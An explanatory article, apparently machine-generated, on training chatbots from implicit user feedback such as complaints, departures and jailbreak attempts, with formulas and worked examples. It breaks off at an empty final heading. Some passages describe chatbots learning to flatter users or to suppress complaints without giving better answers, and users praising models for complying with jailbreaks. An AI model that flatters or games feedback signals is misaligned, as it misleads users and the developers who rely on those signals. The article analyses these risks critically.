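# Disengagement, frustration and jailbreak attempts as implicit feedback for training chatbots

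## Implicit feedback and how chatbots are trained on it

Implicit feedback is evidence about the quality of a chatbot's answer that comes from what the user does or writes next. For example, the user might complain, rephrase the request, try to talk the chatbot out of a refusal, or leave. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on request or through a rating control, such as a thumbs-down button or a choice between two answers. Researchers now try to use implicit feedback to train the same chatbots that users were reacting to.

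In an invented example, a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter about her broken boiler, and the model returns a page on tenants' rights. She asks again for a short letter asking her landlord to send someone. The model writes a letter, but it threatens court action. She replies that this is no good because she has to stay on good terms with him, and asks for a friendly letter. The third answer is friendly. She then asks how to override the boiler's safety cut-out herself, and the model refuses because a faulty gas appliance can kill. She tells the model to imagine it is a heating engineer writing a training manual. It refuses again, and she closes the chat window.

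Each of her reactions is a cue, meaning one observable piece of implicit feedback, and a developer could learn something different from each. Her rephrased request suggests that the first answer fell short, and its wording reveals more of her user intent (what she wanted the answer to achieve). Her complaint has both a polarity (it counts against the answer) and feedback content (the letter should have been friendly). Her mention of a heating engineer is a jailbreak attempt, an effort to make the model produce what its rules or training lead it to refuse. It shows that she still wanted the instructions, but not whether the model's refusal was justified, because it ought not to fulfil the request, or an over-refusal, because the request was legitimate. Her departure is even harder to interpret, since she may have left annoyed about the boiler or content with her letter.

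### Training after pretraining

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, but this does not yet make it a helpful chatbot. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes two further phases. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. In the optional second phase, they train it on people's preferences between answers.

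The usual way to use preferences begins with a reward model, a model that scores answers. People see two answers to the same request and pick one. Developers then fit the reward model to these pairs with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If *r(x, y)* is the score of answer *y* to request *x*, the probability that people prefer answer *y⁺* to answer *y⁻* is

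$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher wins about 73% of the time. Fitting adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the data determine which of two answers is better but not whether either is good.

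Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train the chatbot. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, give its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For one pair it is

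$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here *π_θ* is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, *π_ref* is the probability that a frozen reference model assigns to it, and *β* sets the scale. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, but it replaces the reward model's score with a measure of how much more likely the answer has become since training began.

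Both methods need pairs of answers. An ordinary user reacts to a single answer, so the tenant's complaint marks the threatening letter as bad but doesn't supply a better one. A developer has to find the second answer elsewhere, perhaps in a later turn of the conversation or in another model's output. KTO, a method that Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2024, uses single answers, each marked good or bad. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) calls it naturally suited to raw feedback from conversations for that reason.

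### Why not just ask for ratings?

Few users rate a chatbot's answers. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 users of Cider Chat, a chat tool for software developers, held about 6,300 conversations over nine weeks, with about 36,000 turns. They rated about 200 of those turns, or 0.6%, and only 2% of the conversations contained a rating. But about two thirds of the conversations had at least one user message after an answer, which the researchers could analyze for sentiment.

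*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports higher rates for an earlier chatbot. Users gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of its messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%, and 19% of conversations included at least one rating. These ratings were informative, because paid raters judged the liked messages good more often than other messages, and the disliked ones much less often. But 69% of users never rated a message. Wang and colleagues cite a far lower second-hand estimate, that only 1–3% of users are willing to rate, and add that those who do often hold extreme opinions.

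Developers could prompt users more often, but Liu and colleagues warn that asking can disrupt the conversation. It is also not how people talk. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, observe that two people in conversation seldom score each other's remarks; they signal agreement or confusion as they go. (The vocabulary in this field is unsettled. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a typed "that's wrong" explicit, because the user says it outright, while Liu and colleagues call the same message implicit. The second usage fits better here, since nobody asked for a verdict.)

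Engineers used implicit feedback before today's chatbots existed. Search engines recorded which results people clicked, and engineers treated a click as weak evidence in favor of that result. Teams working on voice assistants later looked for signs of dissatisfaction in spoken commands. *Beyond Turing* (2019) proposed judging conversational agents by thumbs ratings and by logs of whether users come back, how long they stay and whether they quit.

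### The two public logs

Companies that run popular chatbots have huge numbers of conversations and mostly keep them private. Published research therefore leans on two public collections.

Zhao and colleagues collected WildChat by letting anyone use GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 for free in exchange for the transcripts, through two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site that hosts AI demonstrations. Users needed no account, but they had to agree on two successive screens to the collection and publication of their data. The conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) came from a website where visitors could talk to a single model, to two anonymous models side by side, or to two models they chose. Many of these visitors had come to test models. The site collected some votes, but the released conversations have no preference labels.

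| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Distinct IP addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Period | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Models | GPT-3.5-Turbo (76%) and GPT-4 (24%) | 25 models; about half the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, an open model |
| Average exchanges per conversation | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Share with more than one exchange | about 41% | about a third |

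In about six out of ten WildChat conversations (last row), the user asked once, received an answer and wrote nothing more, so the only implicit feedback in the transcript is that the user left.

What a cue means also depends on why someone is using the chatbot. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) studies 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which it treats as evaluation sessions, and finds that adversarial and explicit prompts cluster near the start. A jailbreak attempt made to test a model's defences is weak evidence that the model failed someone with a real need. Liu and colleagues judge WildChat to be closer to everyday use, and its conversations are longer.

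Neither log is good for following one person over time, which a developer would want to do to learn whether a dissatisfied user ever came back. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) cites the limited metadata of LMSYS-Chat-1M as a drawback. WildChat includes a scrambled form of each IP address, but addresses change and people share them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) treats its user-level results from WildChat with caution for reasons like these. That study used WildChat-4.8M, a larger release that runs to July 2025, but kept only conversations from before September 2024 because the later data contains huge spikes in daily traffic.

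Researchers also filter these logs to suit their question. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) sampled 100,000 conversations from the English part of WildChat, after removing those with an immediate refusal and those tagged as adversarial or explicit. This filtering is sensible for a study of ordinary failures, but it discards most of the evidence on refusals and jailbreak attempts.

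Both logs also mostly record reactions to systems from 2023 and early 2024. Today's chatbots are much better, so the complaint rates in these logs may not hold for them.

### How often users give feedback

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, drew 10,000 cases from WildChat, each with an answer and the user's next message, and had a language model (gpt-oss-120b) sort those messages. About 82% came out neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, however, report feedback in about 30% of conversations. One of them read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M that had more than one exchange, set aside the offensive and the non-English ones, and found feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. (That is nearer 35%.)

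The two results are compatible because Peng and colleagues counted messages, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted conversations with at least one complaint. Suppose each follow-up message had an 18% chance of containing feedback, independently of the others. The chance that a conversation contained any feedback would then be 1 − 0.82², or 33%, with two follow-ups and 45% with three. Real complaints tend to cluster, which would lower these figures, but the rate per conversation would still be higher than the rate per message.

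Studies also define feedback differently. Peng and colleagues instructed their classifier to label a message as feedback only on strong evidence, and to treat a follow-up question without a clear signal as neutral. Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted rephrased requests and requests for clarification as feedback, and these make up 61 of the 101 cases they found. The other 40 are corrections, bare complaints and praise. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) labels requests for clarification separately from negative feedback. When Peng and colleagues checked a sample by hand, about 14% of the neutral messages were questions related to the previous answer. A looser definition could count these as feedback, which would raise the share of messages with feedback from 18% to as much as 29%.

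Two teams can differ by even more than that when they label the same log. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages (88%). They counted a request to label the y-axis of a plot as negative feedback, since it implies that the plot fell short. The sample is small and its conversations run long, but chance alone can't explain the gap between 18% and 88%. Much of the gap must come from differences in what the labellers counted as feedback.

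Counting by conversation doesn't always give a high figure either. Wang and colleagues used a set of 88,920 conversations derived from WildChat, which GPT-4 had labelled using a rubric learned from rated conversations. About 12% showed dissatisfaction and 5% showed satisfaction.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also ran an automatic count over the 334,319 LMSYS conversations with more than one exchange and found feedback in 115,312 of them, or 34%. This matches their hand count, but perhaps partly because errors in both directions cancel out. On the hand-labelled conversations, the same method marked 134 passages as feedback, of which only 58 were correct, and missed 43 of the 101 real cases. The researchers also suggest that feedback becomes more common as models improve, because a comparable sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot contained only 11 instances, despite 48 errors by the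 bot. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the two datasets have different users and interfaces.

The counts agree much better on praise. Peng and colleagues found it in 1% of follow-up messages, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports it in 1.25% of user messages, and it accounts for 9 of the 101 cases that Don-Yehiya and colleagues labelled by hand. Satisfied users often just end the conversation. They have less reason to thank a model than to correct it, because a correction may get them a better answer. A developer who trains on these logs therefore has many answers to mark as bad and few to mark as good. Most of the satisfied users are among those who left without comment, a group that also includes users who gave up.

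## From a user's reaction to a failed intent: the argument and its premises

A developer who trains a chatbot on cues must infer from a user's reaction how the model should change. When the tenant calls the threatening letter no good, the developer makes letters like it less likely, for her and for everyone else. This inference depends on six premises, and each has an everyday counterexample.

1. The developer has detected the cue correctly. A shop owner pastes in a customer's email that reads "this is useless, I want a refund" and asks for a polite reply. A program that searches for complaints flags her message.
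2. The answer caused the reaction. A man closes the chat halfway through a recipe because his train has arrived.
3. The reaction shows that the answer did not meet the user's intent. A student asks whether her proof is correct, learns that it isn't, and swears. She wanted to know, and now she does.
4. The model ought to serve that intent. A man asks how to read his wife's messages without her knowledge, and complains when the model refuses.
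5. Users who give cues stand for those who do not. An accountant objects to a wrong tax rule. A hundred other people get the same rule and don't notice the mistake.
6. The link between the cue and quality survives training on the cue. A restaurant that pays its waiters by how few complaints they pass on will soon hear fewer complaints about the same food. A chatbot could likewise learn to prevent complaints without giving better answers.

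The premises don't have to hold every time. Some users leave because their train has arrived, but this happens after good and bad answers alike, so it adds noise without bias, and more data reduces its effect. Swearing is a bigger problem if people swear more at honest bad news than at false reassurance, because collecting more examples would then only make a developer more certain that honesty is a fault.

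### How much a cue shows

Bayes' rule determines how far a cue should change a developer's opinion of an answer. Write *F* for a failed answer, *G* for a good one and *c* for the cue:

$$P(F\mid c)=\frac{P(c\mid F)\,P(F)}{P(c\mid F)\,P(F)+P(c\mid G)\,P(G)}$$

Take some invented numbers. One answer in five fails. Users leave after 60% of failures and 40% of good answers, and they write "that's wrong" after 30% of failures and 1% of good answers. Out of 1,000 answers, this gives:

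| Cue | After the 200 failures | After the 800 good answers | Probability that the answer failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User leaves | 120 | 320 | 0.27 |
| User writes "that's wrong" | 60 | 8 | 0.88 |

The answer already had a 20% chance of being a failure before the user left, and the departure raises that chance only slightly. How much a reaction changes the estimate depends on the ratio of its rate after failures to its rate after good answers. Leaving is only 1.5 times as common after a failure, whereas the complaint is 30 times as common. But 140 of the 200 failures here draw no complaint, so an answer that nobody complained about still has a 15% chance of being a failure.

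The result also depends on how good the model is. If only 5% of answers fail and users behave as before, an answer that gets the reply "that's wrong" has a 0.61 probability of having failed, because there are now 19 good answers for every bad one. A complaint about a strong model is therefore weaker evidence of failure than the same complaint about a weak one, unless users also become more careful about complaining.

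Detection errors weaken the inference further. Liu and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in their hand-labelled conversations. About 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found 36% of the feedback in the conversations. If about 61% of the complaints a detector flagged were real and the rest were ordinary messages, the probability that a flagged complaint in the invented example meant failure would fall from 0.88 to 0.6.

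Weak cues can still be useful across many conversations. If a new model fails on 10% of requests instead of 20%, the departure rate in the example falls from 44% to 42% and the complaint rate from 6.8% to 3.9%. A developer would need about 5,000 conversations with each model for the difference in departures to reach two standard errors, and about 500 for the difference in complaints.

This works only if nothing else about the models affects the cue. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), which studied mouse movements and gaze as implicit feedback, found that users' behaviour varies widely and depends strongly on the length of the response. If departures also depend on length, a model that writes shorter answers could look better or worse than an equally good rival, and collecting more conversations wouldn't correct the error.

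A log doesn't contain the two rates that Bayes' rule needs. To get them, someone has to judge a sample of answers independently, or the developer has to estimate how users react. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, modelling a recorded cue as the product of a preference and a tendency to act on it.

### Reactions as choices

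So far a reaction has been a symptom, like a cough. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat it as a choice. They wrote about robots, which can learn what people want from demonstrations, corrections, spoken instructions or an off switch. In their account each of these behaviours is a choice from a set of options, often one that nobody has spelled out, and people tend to choose the option that does best by the reward they have in mind. In its simpler form, the probability that a person picks option *c\** is

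$$P(c^*\mid r,\mathcal{C})=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

Here *𝒞* is the set of options, and the reward *r* scores what the robot does. A button or a sentence has no reward of its own, so the grounding function *ψ* translates each option into robot behaviour. The number *β* measures how reliably the person picks the best option.

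With an off switch, for example, the person can either press it or do nothing. Pressing it translates into the robot's movements up to that moment, followed by standing still, while doing nothing translates into the whole movement the robot was going to make. A press is therefore evidence that the person prefers the interrupted movement to the full one. Bayes' rule turns this into a revised belief about the reward by multiplying the prior probability of each possible *r* by the formula's result and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one.

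With two options and *β* = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. In a paired comparison, the developer knows which two answers the person saw, but after an ordinary reaction has to guess what the person was choosing between. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to worse conclusions about the reward.

The same transcript supports different conclusions about why the tenant left, depending on what else she could have done. If her only alternative was to argue with the model again, she left because she expected little from arguing. If she had a search engine open in another tab, she may have left because she expected more from searching. If she was late for work, she was hardly choosing between answers.

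The assumption about rationality matters as much. Suppose correcting the model is worth two points more to a dissatisfied user than leaving. With *β* = 1, she corrects it 88% of the time, so her departure would be fair evidence that she had nothing to correct. With *β* = 0.1, she corrects it only 55% of the time, so her departure would be very weak evidence. People who are tired, hurried or new to chatbots plausibly have a low *β*. A developer who assumes the same high value for everyone will infer too much from these users' behavior.

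Complaints also need to be interpreted in light of what the user expected. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot for how well it does relative to their expectations. They therefore interpret a punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person expected, which the robot may never have produced. A user accustomed to a strong chatbot may complain about an answer that would have delighted her two years earlier.

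People also choose which kind of reaction to give, which Jeon and colleagues call a meta-choice. If someone switches a robot off instead of correcting it, that suggests switching it off was the better remedy. By the same reasoning, a user who leaves without complaining has decided that a complaint wasn't worth typing, whether or not she got what she wanted.

A developer can combine several reactions by multiplying their probabilities if the reactions are independent once the reward is fixed. In the invented example, the probability of failure after "that's wrong" followed by a departure would then be 0.92. In practice, the same annoyance often causes both reactions, so multiplying counts it twice. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

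### Request, intent, satisfaction and interest

The formula also assumes that the person's choices serve one stable aim. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to check his business plan for mistakes. His literal request covers the spelling and the sums. His intent is to get a bank loan, so a model that fixes the commas but ignores an impossible sales forecast does what he asked without helping him get the loan. His momentary satisfaction would be highest if the model called the plan brilliant. His considered interest, meaning what he would want if he were well informed and had thought it over, may be not to borrow against his house at all.

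Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, draws a similar distinction between revealed preferences, which a person's behaviour shows, and informed preferences, which the person would have if rational and informed. Gabriel grants that an AI system can obtain behavioural data, which could help it respond in real time, but finds no clear reason why revealed preferences should determine what the system ought to do. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since a person may click on a link without benefiting from it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as evidence of the values and reasons behind them, but rejects them as the target of alignment.

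Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, work out what happens when someone mistakes behaviour for preference. For example, a guest at a party empties a bowl of crisps. A kind host might refill it, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, she might have welcomed the refill.

Their model applies this to online feeds of posts and videos. Each user has an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", whose preferences count as the user's real ones. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability *q*. While its interest lasts, each item brings an average value of *v̄* and costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. With probability *p*, an item hooks system 1, and the user goes on to the next item whatever system 2 wants. For someone who chooses to visit, the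 expected number of items *T* and the expected net benefit *S* are

$$E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad E[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first term covers the items that system 2 wanted, and the second covers the items the user consumed afterwards because she couldn't stop.

With *W* = 1, *v̄* = 1.5, *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0, the user views five items on average and gains 2.5. Now the platform changes its content, and the operator records that the average session has grown to seven items. This could be because the new content holds system 2's interest for longer (*q* ≈ 0.86), which raises her gain to 3.5, or because it is merely harder to put down (*p* ≈ 0.67), which lowers her gain to 0.5.

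If the operator keeps raising *p*, sessions grow to 7.5 items, at which point the user gains nothing. If *p* rises any further, she stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when content changes only in this way, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit. The operator in their model wants users to be happy, and maximises engagement on the assumption that longer sessions mean happier users.

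The length of a chatbot conversation is even harder to interpret than time spent on a feed, because a long conversation may consist of five attempts to get one usable letter. But the conflict between impulse and reflection applies to chatbots too. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people over weeks of using AI that tended to affirm their views. It made them feel good in the moment, yet they reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions over the course of the study. When participants could choose, most took the sycophantic AI because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because of the quality of its advice. A developer who treated that choice as a judgment of the advice would train the chatbot to flatter users.

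Developers still have reason to train for intent rather than considered interest. Nobody observes considered interest directly, so a developer would have to decide what users would want on reflection, and could easily be wrong or overbearing. Intent is a more modest target, and the user's next message often clarifies it.

Even so, a user's intent can be misinformed or harmful, as *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) points out. Liu and colleagues found that requests in public chat logs that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read the praised requests, they saw that users tended to praise the model for going along with improper requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these users were attempting a jailbreak and used praise to encourage the model. A developer who rewards every praised answer would therefore reward these answers too.

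### Which turn was at fault

Even if a complaint is real, the answer caused it and the request was reasonable, the developer still has to work out what to change. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, which means dividing the credit or blame for an outcome among the steps that led to it. The simplest approach is to blame the latest answer. Liu and colleagues do this, but acknowledge that a user may be objecting to an earlier answer.

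Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, give the example of an assistant that asks a traveller which departure time would suit them. The traveller replies, "Not before 6 p.m.", but the assistant records that the flight must leave before six. This could happen at turn two of a longer conversation. The assistant then asks about price and stops, understands the replies, and at turn six proposes the best flight that fits its notes. The traveller rejects the proposal, although it was sensible given those notes. A "bad" label at turn six would discourage the sensible step and leave the misreading at turn two uncorrected.

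Their method, Loci, estimates how likely each earlier note is to have ruled out what the user wanted. It begins with a list of everything the user might want. For each note *i*, it adds up the probability of all the possibilities that the note excludes:

$$c_i=\sum_{x} b(x)\,\big[1-\tilde\ell_i(x)\big]$$

Here *b(x)* is the probability, after the rejection, that the user wants *x*, and *ℓ̃ᵢ(x)* is 1 if note *i* allows *x* and 0 otherwise. In a simple case, exactly one note is wrong, and three equally likely flights each fit all the notes but one. Two leave after six, and the other costs more than the recorded limit. The note about time is then wrong with probability 2/3, and the note about price with probability 1/3.

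The researchers tested Loci on yes-or-no questions after planting errors in the notes, so they knew which notes were wrong. At the highest error rate, Loci ranked a wrong note first in 74.4% of failed conversations, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative. It still ranked a correct note first in about a quarter of them, even with a fixed list of possible wishes. In freer conversations between language models, using Loci's rankings to repair the notes cut the average number of extra turns needed to reach the right answer by 46–79%. But no one has a complete list of what users might want from a chatbot, for example when they ask for help with a letter.

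Developers can more easily identify which turn caused a failure when they can check the final answer. *TRACE* (2026) estimates the credit for each turn of an AI agent that searches for facts. In one failed search, the agent found the correct answer but then mistook its own paraphrase for a second candidate and discarded what it had found. That turn scored −4.83. Developers can't calculate such a score for the tenant's letter because they have no correct answer to compare it with.

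The delay between a mistake and the reaction can also be short. *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff* (2021), an earlier study of customer service, describes a customer who asked a chatbot to recommend something for a skin problem and got an irrelevant answer at turn four. The customer was annoyed in the next two turns. Treating each annoyed message as a separate failure would have counted the same bad answer twice.

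Sometimes the problem starts with the user's prompt. A man writes, "Do something for my sister's birthday", gets a poem, and complains that he needed a speech. The poem was a reasonable guess, but perhaps the model shouldn't have guessed. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models in simulated conversations and found that they performed 39% worse on average when the request was spread over several turns than when a single message contained all of it. The models often made assumptions early, attempted a final answer too soon, and then relied on it too heavily. Newer models may do better. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop to a gap between what users express and what models understand, and argues that larger models alone won't close it.

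A complaint about an unstated wish may also be useless as a general lesson. In an example from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan, but not everyone who asks for a pasta recipe wants a vegan one. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to classify real complaints by whether they should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and only 47.9% were classified as applying. A human reviewer checked a sample of these classifications and agreed with 86% of them.

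The complaints it accepted did contain usable information. A small model asked to revise the faulty answers resolved 53% of the problems when it could read the complaint and 26% when it couldn't. The exact figures are uncertain because another model did the scoring, and its scores agreed only weakly with human labels on these real conversations. The rejected complaints could still help a chatbot that remembers each user's preferences. For other chatbots, the better lesson from the birthday poem may be to ask what the occasion calls for before writing, which a "bad" label on the poem doesn't teach.

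## Disengagement: leaving, silence and short replies

Most users who have finished with a chatbot write nothing, so developers have no complaint to learn from. Disengagement means withdrawing from a conversation. The user may leave, ignore the chatbot's question, reply more briefly than before or drop the topic. People do each of these after good answers as well as bad ones. The table gives an invented pair of cases for each behavior.

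| What the log contains | The answer served the user | The answer failed the user |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, then nothing | A cook asks for 350°F in Celsius, reads "about 177" and turns on the oven | A man asks why his washing machine leaks, gets twelve possible causes and rings a plumber |
| A question from the chatbot that nobody answers | A student has her corrected proof and ignores an offer of more exercises | A traveller sees a fifth question about his dates and books elsewhere |
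| The reply "ok" | A nurse on a short break has what she needs | A teenager has stopped reading the chatbot's lecture |
| A new subject | A job applicant has finished her cover letter and wants a recipe | She has given up on the letter and wants a recipe |

The request helps distinguish the first pair, because a temperature conversion needs only one answer and a leaking machine usually needs more. Past behaviour helps distinguish the third. A nurse who has sent one-word replies throughout hasn't withdrawn by sending another, but a teenager who was writing whole paragraphs a minute ago and now sends one word probably has. The job applicant's two transcripts could be identical. Text logs also don't usually record when a user closes the window, so a user who has left looks the same as one who is still reading until enough time has passed.

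### Good abandonment

Web search engineers had this problem years earlier. They generally treated an abandoned query, where the user neither clicked on a result nor searched again, as a sign of dissatisfaction. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, argued that this was often a mistake. They called an abandonment good if the results page itself gave the user what she needed. Someone who types "1 USD in GBP", for example, can read the rate on the page and leave.

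The researchers, who worked at Google, sampled queries from one week in autumn 2008 after which the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours. They took 400 queries from phones and 400 from computers in each of the United States and Japan, and 1,000 of each in China. For every query, they first judged whether an ideal results page could have met the user's need. They judged that it could for the exchange rate query, but not for one about how to do well in a telephone interview at Amazon, because that answer takes more reading than a results page can hold.

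| Abandoned queries that an ideal page could have answered | United States | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 54.8% | 49.8% | 32.3% |
| Computers | 31.8% | 23.3% | 19.0% |

These are upper bounds, because a results page doesn't always include an answer that it could have shown. For example, someone who wanted the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport into New York got a page that didn't contain it. Li and colleagues looked at the pages Google returned and judged that about 70% of the answerable phone queries and 56% of the answerable computer queries had clearly or possibly received an answer. On Chinese phones the figure was over 80%, so roughly 40% of all abandoned queries there may have been good abandonments. Even this lower figure rests on the researchers' judgement, because they couldn't ask the users.

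Whether abandoning a search is a good sign depends heavily on what people ask, and also on what the results page can do. Weather queries made up 18% of the potentially good abandonments on phones in China and less than 1% on computers there. Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, recount that abandonment counted as a sign of dissatisfaction until search engines moved towards giving answers directly. They call predicting good abandonment a hard problem. Williams, Kiselava and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, say it is harder on phones, because search providers try to satisfy phone users on the results page.

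The meaning of leaving therefore changed as search improved. A chatbot gives nearly every answer on the page, so users probably leave because they have what they need more often than they did in search, and better answers should make this more common. A developer who penalised every departure would also penalise answers that left the user with nothing more to ask.

### When staying is the aim

If someone chatting with a bot about films for company leaves early, the reply may have been dull, because the conversation is what they came for. A user with a tax question wants to finish quickly, so leaving early may just mean that the question was answered.

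Suppose that one reply in five fails, both for factual questions and in social chat (all numbers here are invented). After a factual question, 90% of users leave if the answer is good and 50% leave if it is bad, because the other half ask again. In social chat, 10% leave after a good reply and 30% after a bad one. By Bayes' rule, a departure lowers the probability that the reply failed from 0.20 to 0.12 for the factual question and raises it to 0.43 in social chat. A developer who pooled the two kinds of conversation would get an average that is wrong for both.

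Disengagement is harder to identify in longer tasks. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) studied OpenHands, a coding agent that writes and runs code over many steps, and invited users to give it up to five stars each time it stopped work. Users rated sessions with GPT-5 about 8% lower than sessions with Claude Sonnet 4, and sent 32% fewer messages in them. The researchers take this to mean that people gave up earlier. Without the ratings, a developer could equally have concluded that GPT-5 needed less correcting.

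A high message count can also be a bad sign. In 20 low-rated sessions the researchers read, users kept writing, with growing frustration, to recover from failed tests and missing software.

### Detecting withdrawal in what users write

In *HERALD*, Liang, Liang and Yu (2021) built a detector of user disengagement for social chatbots. They define engagement as willingness to continue the conversation, which fits social chat better than a practical question about tax. They identified four groups of replies that signal disengagement, using transcripts from several chatbots. The table gives each group's share of user turns in their two main datasets.

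| Group | Example | Spoken chatbot | Text chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about the chatbot's replies | "You already asked me that." | 1.93% | 1.95% |
| Dislike of the topic | "I don't care." | 1.90% | 3.45% |
| Request to change the topic or stop | "Let's talk about something else." | 5.20% | 2.92% |
| Ending on a non-positive reply | "I don't know." or "Yeah. Okay." | 20.13% | 4.86% |

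All four groups require a reply, so they exclude users who leave in silence. Busy and bored users are hardest to tell apart in non-positive endings, which are four times as common in speech as in text. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is because people have less time to think when they answer aloud. If so, many of these flat replies are due as much to answering aloud as to the conversation itself.

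Hand-labelling thousands of turns is slow, so the researchers wrote search patterns for each kind of reply, with dozens of alternative phrasings, and combined these with an existing classifier of conversational moves. Their program splits each reply into segments. A complaint, an expression of dislike or a request to stop counts as disengagement in any segment, but a non-positive answer counts only in the last one, so the program classes "No. Have you?" as engaged.

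Labels made this way contain mistakes. The patterns flagged "Oh I disagree. I think the movie was fantastic" because of the word "disagree". To find such errors, the researchers used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players in this case are the *N* labelled turns in the training set *D*. The winnings *v(S)* measure how well a classifier built from a subset *S* of them predicts a small set of hand-labelled turns. The value of turn *i* is its average contribution to all the subsets it could join:

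$$s_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Trying every subset of thousands of turns is infeasible, so the researchers used a simple classifier that labels each turn by its ten most similar neighbours, for which the values can be calculated quickly and exactly. They entered every training turn twice, once as engaged and once as disengaged, and deleted the entries with negative values. When a turn's original label is wrong, the entry with the opposite label tends to remain. They then trained BERT, a small language model, on the remaining entries.

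The finished detector reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on engaged and disengaged turns) of about 86% on both datasets. The patterns and the classifier of conversational moves alone had reached 78% on the spoken chatbot and 77% on the text chatbots. BERT trained on the uncleaned labels had reached 81% and 79%. Cleaning the labels required 67 and 52 hand-labelled conversations, less than an hour's work for each dataset. Without the fourth group, accuracy before training and cleaning fell from 78% to 58% on the spoken chatbot, so most of the detection there depended on flat endings.

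Disengaged turns are uncommon, which limits how useful such a detector is to a developer. Two experts marked about 18% of the spoken turns and 11% of the text turns as disengaged. If the detector was right 86% of the time on both engaged and disengaged turns, then the experts had marked only 58% of the spoken turns it flagged, and 43% of the text turns, as disengaged. The experts also worked from transcripts, so they could not ask a user whether she was bored or busy, just as Li and colleagues could not ask a searcher whether he had found his taxi fare.

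### Choosing replies by their engagement cues

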